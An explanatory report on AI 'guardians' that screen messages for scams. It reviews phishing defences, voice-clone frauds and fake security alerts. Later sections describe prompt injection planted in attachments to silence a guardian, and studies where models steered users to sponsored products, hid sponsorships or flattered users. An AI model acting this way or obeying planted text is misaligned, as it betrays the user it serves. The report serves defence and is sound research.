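An email filter with a 99.9% success rate can still let through many dangerous emails. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) gives the example of UC San Diego Health, which has some 23,000 employees and receives about 30 million emails a month. Its filter blocks half of them. At a success rate of 99.9%, roughly 15,000 potentially malicious emails could still get through each month. That is fewer than one per employee, which is manageable, but an attacker may need only one to work.

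The best public evidence on pooled reports comes from a company that gave its staff a button for reporting suspicious email. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 of the company's employees over 15 months. About 10% of the reports on these emails arrived within five minutes and 30 to 40% within half an hour. The paper estimates that if a real campaign reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, someone would very probably report it within five minutes.

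Staff also kept reporting throughout the 15 months. About 68% of their reports were correct, which was good enough because a second filter checked them first and left only one or two a day for a human to check. In the last five months, staff sent in 918 reports of real phishing emails. By searching for similar messages, the researchers traced these to 252 large campaigns with 28,830 emails, whereas the reports alone would have identified at most 918.

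### Why no antivirus program can be perfect

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. The oldest way to detect one is to look for a signature, a piece of code known to occur in that virus. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) gives the example of a virus whose copies all begin with the line 1234567. A computer can refuse to run any program that begins that way, but the attacker only has to change the line to 123456 to get past the check. Signatures therefore work well against exact copies but badly against anything new. Google reports that 63% of the malicious documents it blocks differ from one day to the next.

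A second method is to watch what a program does and raise an alarm if, for example, it starts to modify many other programs. Legitimate programs sometimes do this too, so a behaviour-based detector needs a threshold for how much suspicious activity to allow. Cohen warned that an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it, and suggested a threshold that keeps adapting so that attackers can't easily work it out.

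Cohen also proved that no program can detect every virus without error. Suppose a detector could correctly identify whether any program was a virus. An attacker could write a program that runs the detector on its own code. If the detector classifies the program as a virus, it does nothing harmful. If not, it infects other programs. Either way, the detector is wrong, so no such detector can exist.

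In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans reaches the same conclusion from Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will finish running. Suppose someone disables a program's ability to infect files, then adds an instruction at the end to infect one. The modified program is a virus only if the original finishes, so a perfect virus detector could also determine whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review similar results for other tasks, including detecting harmful behaviour that waits for a trigger.

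People buy antivirus programs anyway, because the proof only shows that every detector must be wrong about some programs. A detector could still be right about nearly all the programs people encounter. Evans explains that antivirus companies choose a balance between annoying customers with false alarms and missing too many viruses.

A computer can also limit the harm a program does without deciding whether it is a virus. For example, the computer can let a suspicious program change only a temporary copy of the files, then delete that copy afterwards. More selective systems could allow some changes and block others. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a system that watches programs and interrupts them could not be perfect, but somebody would have to write a precise definition of harmful behaviour that doesn't include useful behaviour.

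Cohen's proof is about computer programs, so it doesn't directly show that nobody can detect all manipulation. But a persuader that tests its drafts on its own copy of a guardian is using the same trick. A good response is to limit the harm that undetected manipulation can do. For example, if Ruth's guardian held back every message containing a work password until the IT desk approved it, it would not have to work out who Daniel is.

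### Do people obey warnings?

Laboratory studies once suggested that people ignore most security warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, checked this with data on more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw in ordinary use. Users continued past only 9 to 23% of the warnings about phishing and malware sites.

They more often ignored SSL warnings, which appear when the browser cannot confirm that it has a secure connection to the right website. Firefox users continued past 33% of these and Chrome users past 70.2%. SSL warnings are often false alarms, because an honest website with a faulty set-up can cause one, while the phishing warnings were almost always right. This may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of warning, but it doesn't explain the difference between the browsers. Firefox required three clicks to continue and by default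 remembered the user's choice for that site. Chrome required one click and showed the warning again on every visit.

Felt, Ainslie and colleagues then redesigned Chrome's warning, as they describe in *Improving SSL Warnings*. They replaced technical terms with a plain statement that attackers might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit card details. They made the safe choice a bright blue button and the unsafe one a grey link that users had to look for. After Google released the new version, people obeyed 62% of these warnings, up from 37%. In tests of the new text, however, people still understood the danger poorly.

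A guardian could use the same techniques to get its user to act safely without understanding why. This helps when there are only seconds to prevent a mistake, but it makes false alarms more harmful, because people will obey those too. A disloyal guardian could also use a blue button to promote the wrong choice.

People pay less attention to warnings they see often. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed people for three weeks and found that they obeyed warnings much less by the end. Obedience fell more slowly, and stayed high, when the warnings kept changing appearance. A guardian that writes a new note each time would have some of this variety, although its user might still tire of being interrupted.

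Researchers disagree about whether warnings should give reasons. *Explain, Don't Just Warn!* (2025) proposes software that writes a specific explanation for each phishing site, because users often ignore generic alerts. Lain and colleagues tested a similar idea on email. Employees who saw no warnings clicked on the simulated phishing emails 3,964 times. Those who saw a short warning clicked 1,427 times, and those who also saw a list of reasons clicked 1,289 times. The difference between the two warning groups could be due to chance.

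This is some evidence that a guardian doesn't have to give reasons for its warnings. But the reasons in that study were technical, such as a link that led somewhere other than the address it displayed. A reason based on a fact about Daniel may matter more to Ruth. The company also put these warnings only on fake phishing emails, so employees never saw one on an honest message and had no cause to doubt them.

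### Training people instead

Many organisations send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. Large trials have found little or no benefit from this training. If it worked well, people might need guardians less.

Lain and colleagues studied a company where half the participants saw a training page if they fell for a fake email. That half went on to take 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, compared with 2,155 in the other half. In a later survey, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. The researchers suggest this false sense of security might explain why the group shown the page did worse.

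Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health to one of four kinds of training or to none. Over eight months, trained employees fell for simulated phishing emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. The choice of email mattered far more, as fewer than 2% of untrained employees fell for a message about resetting an Outlook password, but 31% fell for one about the holiday policy.

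Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who finished an interactive lesson were about 19% less likely to fail later tests than those who did not, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Those who completed several lessons without interactive exercises were more likely to fail. Training had looked better in earlier laboratory studies, probably because volunteers spent much longer on it. A guardian that performs well with paid volunteers could likewise do worse in everyday use.

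Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested lectures and interactive exercises on 12,511 employees of a financial technology company. Neither significantly changed how often employees clicked on phishing emails or reported them. The click rate rose from 7% for the easiest emails to 15% for the hardest, which had few visible errors and fitted the company's normal business. A language model can cheaply write emails like the hardest ones.

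Some people are also consistently easier to deceive. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns of fake emails sent to 19,341 university employees. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people, such as their jobs or technical skill. Clicking and seeing the training page that followed seems to have raised the chance of another click by somewhere between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. This effect largely disappeared when the page discussed the emotions and mental shortcuts that phishing exploits, or urged people to report suspicious emails.

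These trials suggest that help at the moment of danger, such as a warning on the email itself, works better than lessons beforehand. They also suggest that the people who most need a guardian will need it for a long time.

### The nearest products today

Some phones already come with parts of a guardian, such as Google's Scam Detection, described earlier. Another part is call screening, in which an automated voice answers an unknown caller, asks who is calling and why, and shows the answer on the screen so the phone's owner can decide whether to pick up. This should deter callers who dial thousands of numbers and hope for a quick conversation, but an AI caller could easily give a pleasant and believable reason for calling.

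People can also paste a suspicious message into a general assistant such as ChatGPT and ask whether it is a scam. The assistant can explain its answer and take follow-up questions, which a spam filter can't do. But it can check only what the user shows it, and it helps only people who are already suspicious. Ruth, for example, would have no reason to ask it about Daniel in the second week.

Independent researchers do not seem to have measured how many scam calls these phone features catch, or how often they interrupt legitimate ones. Google's story of the IT professional describes a single success, so it can't show how often the features fail. Tests of general assistants on collections of scam messages would not provide these figures either, because they don't measure whether people would decide to ask the assistant about a message.

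Independent tests of Chrome's phishing protection give much lower figures than the 99.9% for Gmail. Wirsz, Wang and colleagues found in *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* that the checks Chrome runs on the user's device detected only 14% of phishing websites. The consumer organisation Which? tested Chrome's protection and reported in *Slipping through the net* that it stopped about a quarter of phishing attacks. Google questioned the validity of those findings.

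These percentages measure different things. Gmail's figure includes huge amounts of crude, easily recognised spam, while Wirsz and colleagues tested the checks meant to go beyond lists of known bad sites. A guardian that reads private messages on a phone would be like those checks, because it would often have to judge something nobody had reported before.

### What changes when the attack is for one person

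Older defences had many chances to recognise an attack because it was sent in bulk. Daniel's messages may exist only on Ruth's phone, so guardians would have no earlier copies to match them against. But an attacker who runs a thousand Daniels might use the same phone numbers, bank accounts or web servers for many of them. Graham thought spammers would find the technical traces of their mail even harder to disguise than its wording. Guardians could share such traces without sharing anyone's private conversations.

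Reports would also come too late. An employee can recognise a phishing email in seconds and report it within minutes, while Ruth may not realise what Daniel is until weeks after she has sent the password. She might then be too embarrassed to tell anyone. Even if she reports him at once, the next victim may meet a woman called Claire who has a different job and writes differently. The report would be more useful if it described the method, such as offering to fix someone's accounts in return for a login.

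Spam filters were probably helped most by the low profit on each message. Graham estimated that at most 15 people in a million responded to spam. Suppose a spammer makes $30 from each of them and pays $100 to send a million emails. The spammer takes in at most $450, so a filter that blocks four-fifths of the emails turns the profit into a loss. Now suppose that running Daniel for three weeks costs $5 in computing per target, that he succeeds with one target in 100, and that each success brings in $50,000. Each target is then worth $500 on average, so guardians would have to stop 99% of his successes before he stopped making money. These figures are invented, apart from the response rate, but any attack with a low cost and a large payoff can stay profitable even when most attempts are blocked. A state that wants secrets, or a misaligned AI that wants access to a computer system, may not care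 about profit at all.

Spammers and virus writers could already test their attacks in advance. Graham and Cohen both recommended varying the defences in response, so that an attacker who beat one would have to start again with the next. A personal guardian could provide this variety if it learned from its own user and kept what it learned private. An attacker could buy the standard version, but not the one that knows how Ruth's colleagues write and what her job allows her to share. Daniel's messages would also influence what the guardian learns, so this learning should not be able to change some rules, such as the one about passwords.

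Graham pointed out that spammers could get around almost any barrier, but they still had to deliver their message. Daniel has the same weakness. He can spend three weeks writing nothing suspicious, and a filter may not catch him in that time, but he gets nothing until he asks for the login.

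## How could attackers impersonate trusted contacts or the guardian itself?

Attackers can copy the voice or face of someone the user trusts, pose as the guardian, or keep the real guardian from seeing or reporting the attack. Cheap software now copies voices so well that a familiar voice is weak evidence of who is speaking. Checks that don't rely on voice or appearance, such as calling back on a known number, still work well against impersonation. They help less against a stranger like Daniel, who isn't pretending to be anyone Ruth knows.

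### Recognising a cloned voice

Voice-cloning software uses a recording of someone to produce new speech in the same voice. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested 604 people with clones of 220 voices, made with a commercial service. One group heard pairs of short clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was its clone, they judged the speaker to be the same about 80% of the time. The other group heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They identified 61% of the clones but mistook 33% of the real voices for AI.

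In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) ran a larger test with 1,290 listeners and the voices of 100 American public figures. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording of the same speaker to be one person 59% of the time, compared with only 69% for two real recordings of one speaker. Because listeners often fail to match even real recordings, a voice that sounds slightly wrong is poor evidence of a fake.

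These two figures show how little a listener learns from a voice. Suppose a caller is equally likely to be Ruth's manager or a clone, and Ruth is as good at comparing voices as these listeners were. If the voice sounds right to her, the chance that the caller is real is:

0.69 ÷ (0.69 + 0.59) = 54%

If it sounds wrong, the chance is 0.31 ÷ (0.31 + 0.41), or 43%. Either way, she has learned little by listening.

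Ruth might do better with the voice of someone she knows well. In nearly four-fifths of the judgments that Tang and Groh collected, the listener did not identify the speaker, and the voices in the other study belonged to strangers. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* points out that people remember the voices of partners and friends very well, so a clone that fools strangers may not fool a partner or friend. But in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), people who heard a clone of a professor they knew recognised it as a clone in only 37% of cases. A professor's voice is less familiar than a husband's, but the participants didn't have to cope with a bad line and a frightening story.

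Software may not reliably detect cloned voices either. Barrington and colleagues note that most tools for detecting fake audio analyse a recording afterwards, and that detecting it during a call is still difficult. Tang and Groh expect that a typical bank voice-recognition system would accept many clones, because it is trained to match voices and a clone is made to sound like the customer.

### Frauds with fake voices and faces

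In February 2026, the chairman of Fideuram, an Italian private bank, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the chief executive of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. It asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. Then a caller who sounded like a senior partner at a well-known law firm confirmed the instruction. The chairman told his finance department to send the money, mostly to accounts in China and Hong Kong. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), the fraudsters had cloned the lawyer's voice with AI. They took €95 million, and the authorities later recovered about €53 million of it. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources for this account, and both banks declined to comment.

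An earlier fraud is better documented because the victim, the British engineering firm Arup, later identified itself (South China Morning Post). An Arup employee in Hong Kong made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (US$26 million) after a video conference with people who appeared to include the firm's chief financial officer. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2024), police said that everyone else on the call was fake and that the fraudsters had used video and audio from YouTube.

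In each case, the attackers who made the original request also faked the second opinion, through the lawyer's call or the colleagues on the screen, so it confirmed nothing. A confirmation is useful only if the user chooses whom to contact and how.

Attackers may give their victims a reason not to check a message with colleagues. *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an email from the indictment in the $129 million case mentioned earlier. An employee of an investment bank received what looked like a note from the chief executive about a deal. It came with a nondisclosure agreement and the name of an outside lawyer to call. Anyone who believed the note would have thought that asking a colleague about it was a breach of contract. No court has convicted the three accused. Honest deals also involve secrecy, so a guardian can't treat every such agreement as fraud, but it could suggest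 asking the company's own legal department.

### How much money people lose

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints mentioning AI that the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received in 2025, with reported losses of $893 million. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of this. Fraudulent business emails and calls, the category closest to the Fideuram case, accounted for $30 million, and romance and similar scams for $19 million. The widely discussed "distress" scams, in which a caller uses the cloned voice of a relative in trouble, accounted for just over $5 million.

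The $893 million in AI-related losses is about 4% of the $20.9 billion that AARP says Americans reported losing to internet crime that year. The true share may be higher. The FBI notes that investment scams cost more than $8 billion in total and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. But the AI-related share would also be small if most scammers worked without AI. The figures also don't show how much of the $893 million victims would have lost anyway, since a complaint can mention AI even if it made no difference.

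### Fake guardians

An attacker can also exploit people's trust in the guardian, for example with an app that has its name and logo, a web page that copies its warnings, or a phone call from a fake support team. People with a good guardian learn to act on its alerts quickly, which makes a false alert more dangerous than an ordinary lie. An attacker might send Ruth a fake alert that correctly identifies Daniel as a fraudster and says she must enter her password to lock him out.

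There seem to be no figures yet on fake AI guardians, but posing as a protector is already profitable. Tech and customer support scams, in which criminals often pretend to fix a computer or protect an account, cost Americans $2.1 billion in 2025, according to the FBI. In recovery scams, fake lawyers or officials offer to get back money lost to earlier fraud. ASIS International, a security professionals' association, reports that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received more than 10,500 complaints about these scams, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion. In one scheme, the fraudsters pretended to work for the IC3.

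The best defence against a fake alert is for users to ignore its buttons, open the guardian in their usual way, and see whether the alert is there too, so they don't have to judge whether it looks genuine. A phone's operating system could also reserve part of the screen for the guardian so that no other app could draw there. Windows has long used a similar idea with Ctrl+Alt+Delete, which ordinary programs can't intercept to show a fake login screen. The guardian's maker could promise that the guardian will never ask for a password or tell anyone to move money to a "safe" account, so any alert that did would be fake.

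Giving each user a secret picture that appears with every genuine alert works less well. Some banks once showed such pictures on their login pages, but researchers found that most people typed their passwords even when the picture was missing.

Operating systems and app stores also check that an update comes from the original developer, which makes it hard to replace an installed guardian with a doctored one. They can't always stop people from installing a lookalike published under another developer's name. None of these measures help if the genuine guardian is disloyal.

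### Deceiving the real guardian

A guardian has to read messages from attackers, which exposes it to prompt injection. An attacker could write that the user has already approved the sender, or that no warnings are needed, and put this text in an attachment or on a linked web page where the user would never notice it. In 2025, security researchers showed that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak information from a user's files without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed that flaw, but the general weakness remains because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is reading as one stream of text.

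Developers can limit the damage by dividing the work. One model reads the messages but has no tools and can only fill in a short form, with entries like "asks for a password: yes". A separate program receives only the form and decides what to do. Planted text could still make the reading model fill in the form wrongly, so the guardian might miss an attack, but it couldn't make the guardian forward Ruth's mail to a stranger.

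Some rules should not depend on a language model. If ordinary software enforces the hold on work passwords suggested earlier, no wording in Daniel's messages can lift it. The guardian can also treat text addressed to it as a warning sign, since Ruth's friends have little reason to write instructions for her security software.

The consequences depend on what the guardian is allowed to do. If an attacker silences a guardian that only gives advice, Ruth is roughly where she would be without one, except that she may take its silence as reassurance. A guardian that can block messages could hide a colleague's warning from her.

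### Avoiding the guardian

Avoiding a guardian is often easier than deceiving it. Daniel avoids it by moving the conversation to another app, and he could also use a work computer, a landline or a relative's phone. Extending the guardian to all of these would greatly reduce Ruth's privacy and still leave gaps.

A more practical approach is to protect the accounts and systems through which an attacker can do harm. An attacker can reach Ruth through dozens of channels, but her money can leave through only a few accounts, and her work password opens only one payment system. Checks on these work even if the guardian has seen none of the conversation. Reuters reports that Fideuram quickly noticed irregularities in the transfers, but the money had already gone. A delay on large payments to new foreign accounts might have given the bank time to stop the transfers.

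Daniel could also persuade Ruth to turn her guardian off. He might truthfully say that it reads all her private messages. She must be able to turn it off, because an assistant that refused would be dangerous if it worked for someone else. But she could set it in advance to shut off only after a day's delay. The guardian could also ask her whether someone suggested turning it off. An honest friend rarely cares whether Ruth has a security assistant, so a yes would be a warning sign. Researchers do not seem to have tested whether such delays and questions protect people.

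### Checks on identity

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) argues that organisations can no longer accept a familiar voice or face on a call without separate verification. A useful check requires something an attacker cannot copy from public recordings.

| Check | What it proves | What it does not prove | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling back on a known number | The person who answers has control of that number | That nobody has hijacked the number, or that the person is honest | Standard advice, but it is unclear how many people follow it |
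| Shared passphrase | The caller knows a secret that both sides agreed earlier | That nobody else has learned the secret | Some families and firms; probably uncommon |
| Cryptographic signature | The message came from the holder of a particular digital key, and nobody has changed it since | Who is holding the device, or whether the message is true | Very common in email and software updates, where it works automatically; people rarely check each other's keys |
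| Content provenance record | Which device or program signed a file, and sometimes how people edited it | That the scene was real, or that a file without a record is fake | Some cameras, phones and AI image generators; files often lose the record when people share them |
| Proof of personhood | A human being obtained the credential | Which human, or whether that person is the one using it | Millions of people have enrolled, but private chats rarely ask for it |

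To call back, the user hangs up and dials a number from their own contacts, a bank card or a company directory. In *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, Huffman (2026) recommends this for any unexpected request for money or a security code. A number in the suspicious message isn't safe to use, because the attacker chose it. If Fideuram's chairman had called the chief executive on a number he already had, he would probably have exposed the fraud within minutes. Criminals can sometimes get around this check by persuading a phone company to move someone's number to a SIM card they control, but the FBI recorded only $17 million in losses from this trick in 2025, down from $49 million in 2023.

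A shared passphrase is much stronger evidence than a voice. Suppose a real relative remembers it 90% of the time and an impostor guesses it once in 1,000 attempts. If the caller is equally likely to be either, a correct answer raises the chance that the call is genuine from 50% to 99.9%, whereas a voice that sounds right raises it only to 54%. These rates are invented, but the difference would be large under any reasonable assumptions. The phrase should not be something that appears online, such as a pet's name, and the person receiving the call should never say it first. If a relative forgets it in a real emergency, the family can still call back.

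Cryptographic signatures use two linked keys: a private key that stays on the sender's device and a public key that the device shares. To sign a message, the device combines the message with the private key to produce a long number. Anyone with the public key can check that the number was made from that message and the matching private key. As long as the underlying mathematics holds, nobody without the private key can produce a number that passes the check, and changing one letter of the message makes the check fail.

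Linking a key to the right person is harder. WhatsApp and Signal let two people compare a code based on their keys, ideally face to face, but few do. A signed email shows which domain it came from, so a fraudster can register a domain that closely resembles a company's and send validly signed messages from it. A guardian would notice that the domain was new or that a contact's key had changed, which most people would miss.

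A content provenance record uses the same kind of signature on a photo, video or sound file. The main standard, C2PA, stores the record with the file. But a camera can correctly sign a photo of a screen showing a fake. Live calls rarely carry provenance records, so these records would not have helped the Arup employee.

Proofs of personhood address a different problem, that of one AI pretending to be thousands of people. In the best-known scheme, World, a device scans a person's irises to check that they have not enrolled before. The person can later prove that they hold a credential without revealing their name. But people can lend or sell their credentials, or let an AI use them. The gangs that run the scam compounds described earlier could use the credentials of the many trafficked workers they hold for their AI.

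### Which check would have stopped Daniel?

Most of these checks would not stop Daniel, because he uses an invented identity. Ruth has no trusted number to call him back on. If they agreed on a passphrase, he would know it. Signatures would show only that the messages came from the same account for three weeks. Requiring proof of personhood might have exposed him as an AI, unless a human accomplice had supplied the proof.

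Calling back would work if Ruth instead rang the firm he named, on a number she or her guardian had found independently. Even if he had stolen a real employee's name, the call would reach that employee, who would never have heard of Ruth.

Even if Daniel passed an identity check, it would not be safe for Ruth to send him the login, because a real Daniel with a real job in finance would still have no right to use her employer's payment system. If the company replaced passwords with passkeys, which many large online services already offer, Ruth would have no password to send. A passkey is a private key, usually stored on the user's devices, that signs a new request from the genuine site at each login. Daniel would have to ask Ruth to share her screen or make a payment for him, and either request would be harder to pass off as help with her accounts.

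## What happens to people who trust the wrong advisor?

People who trust the wrong advisor often follow its advice, and many never find out that their trust was misplaced. In experiments, people accepted false answers from an AI that had been right before, preferred AI that flattered them, and mostly failed to notice when a chatbot steered them towards a sponsor's product. A compromised advisor is a trusted assistant that serves someone other than its user. The most alarming kind, a model that acts against its user to pursue its own goals, has so far appeared only in laboratories.

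### Why a guardian would make a good manipulator

Anyone who controlled Ruth's guardian would have little need for Daniel, because the guardian can learn from her mail and calendar what he spends two weeks finding out, such as what worries her and when she is tired. In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, Schneier (2025) expects a good assistant to need a closer view of its user's life than an email provider, a social network or a phone has. Even without such access, a chatbot can learn a lot about its user. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) cites research showing that language models can infer personal details and even ways of thinking from routine questions.

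Ruth also consults her guardian just before she decides, when a few words can matter most. It can turn her against other sources without seeming odd, because its job is to warn her about people. It could tell her that a call from the IT desk looks like a scam. Or it could say nothing about Daniel, which would leave no false statement for anyone to find later.

*The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) is named for a situation in which people trust an AI that seems supportive but pursues goals that conflict with theirs. Erickson lists four resulting harms: covert advertising, political propaganda, nudges towards certain behaviour, and surveillance.

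### What a good record proves

People may keep trusting an AI advisor even after it has repeatedly been wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five science and logic questions with an AI that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In one experiment, the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. When the AI had been right four times in a row and then argued for a false answer, 96% of students accepted it. When the AI had been wrong four times in a row, 61% still accepted its answer to the last question, compared with about 40% expected by chance. The researchers had picked a last question that each student was unsure about, and the students had nothing at stake, so these rates would be lower for a decision like Ruth's.

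When students received no feedback, the AI's record no longer helped them judge its advice. An AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. A guardian's user rarely gets clear feedback either. If Ruth's guardian flags a stranger as a fraud and she blocks him, she never learns whether he was one.

The students who had a bad advisor and received feedback realised that the advisor was often wrong. But they thought honest mistakes and deliberate deception were about equally likely, although the AI had instructions to mislead them. In another of the experiments, AI advisors persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisors 65%, and a good track record helped the AI advisors more than the human ones.

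A good record is weak evidence that an advisor is loyal. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), a philosophical paper, describes "Malevolent Melanie", who is helpful and cooperative because she plans to steal her victim's money later. Her motive undermines the reason to trust her that each helpful act seems to give. Suppose 2% of advisors are like Melanie and give the same advice as loyal ones until a decision makes betrayal worthwhile. After a thousand good answers, the chance that an advisor is disloyal is still 2%, because both kinds would have given those answers. The record is evidence only of competence, which makes a disloyal advisor more dangerous.

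An advisor can become disloyal because its owner profits from the user's choices, because its training rewarded it for pleasing people, because an outsider has gained influence over it, or because the model has goals of its own. The evidence and remedies differ for each cause.

### The owner's interests

Advertising has already reached the main assistants. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), the companies' own documentation mostly describes clearly labelled ads. ChatGPT can show them below its answers to users on its Free and Go plans, and Google can show them above, below or inside its AI summaries. Steering within the advice itself is much harder to see than a labelled ad, which users can ignore.

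*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models handle a conflict of interest when acting as a flight-booking assistant. The instructions said that the company earned a commission from certain airlines, and encouraged but did not require the model to favour them. The model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%.

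A model that did well on one test could do badly on another. Claude Opus 4.5 seldom pushed the expensive flight, but in a test of disclosure it failed to mention the sponsorship 98% of the time. GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsor's offer in 71% of trials when the offer was likely to harm the user, such as a predatory loan. Newer models have replaced all of these, but the experiment shows that an owner may need only a mild suggestion in the instructions to make a model favor a sponsor.

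An AI advisor can steer customers toward sponsored products, and they seldom notice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* found that 61% of people chose a sponsored book after an AI promoted it, compared with 22% of those who used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top. Chance alone would have produced 20%. When the chatbot listed the sponsored books first but didn't promote them, 27% of people chose one, so most of the influence came from what the AI wrote. When the AI was instructed to hide its intent, only about one in seven people reported any bias. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by only about 5 percentage points.

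An owner might also want to change its users' politics. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that favoured one side. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that these participants were twice as likely as people without an assistant to write a paragraph supporting that side, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

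*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, the autocomplete study in which warnings failed to help, found a similar shift in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that participants were unaware their views had changed.

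These were single sessions in which people had to write about the subject. Covert persuasion had very little effect in the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, where the subject seldom came up. A guardian would probably fall somewhere in between, because people would ask it about the news and about arguments they had read.

A change to a chatbot's instructions can quickly reach every user. In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed because the change was so clumsy, but they would have been less likely to notice a slight preference for one side in answers about politics.

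### Training that rewards pleasing the user

An advisor can also mislead its user without anyone intending it. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of the assistants' answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The result is sycophancy, a habit of flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average. The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. People who talked to a flattering AI rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than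 people who talked to a more balanced one. They were also about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

Participants trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026), a commentary on such research, notes that people could not tell flattering answers from objective ones because both seemed equally neutral. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), an experiment with 1,000 people, found that participants also considered an AI more trustworthy, competent and persuasive when it agreed with them on the topic.

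A guardian that learned to flatter its user could stop protecting her, even if no one attacked it. Ruth likes Daniel, so she would rate warnings about him poorly and reassurance highly. A guardian that learned from her ratings would soon stop warning her.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real use and comes from Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. The researchers used AI to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. The researchers call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next.

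Severe cases were rare. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. Milder problems were much more common in some areas. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

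In the risky conversations, the AI confirmed what users already suspected more often than it invented facts, which was rare. It told some users they were right about being stalked or persecuted, and treated ordinary coincidences as proof. Others asked for the exact words to send to a partner or relative, sent them, and regretted it, and some of them wrote afterwards, "It wasn't me."

In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, positive ratings were more common than average when the conversation had at least moderate potential for disempowerment. This was also true when users had clearly adopted a false belief, but not when they showed signs, often including regret, of having acted against their values. People seem to object to bad advice only once they see its effects.

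The study covers one company's product, and another Claude model did the classifying. It also examined each conversation separately, so it would miss influence that built up over months. But the researchers had access to data outsiders lack, and they published results that reflect badly on their own product.

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of making ChatGPT agreeable to build trust, then abusing that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence. Iowa's attorney general accused the company of "pretending to be their fake friend". OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system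 can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards. These are allegations, and they concern a general chatbot, but a guardian trained the same way could have the same faults.

### Influence from outside

An outsider could impersonate a guardian or plant instructions for it, as described earlier, but simpler methods may be enough. An ordinary assistant may reveal its user's secrets when someone asks politely, or change its advice after reading a false claim.

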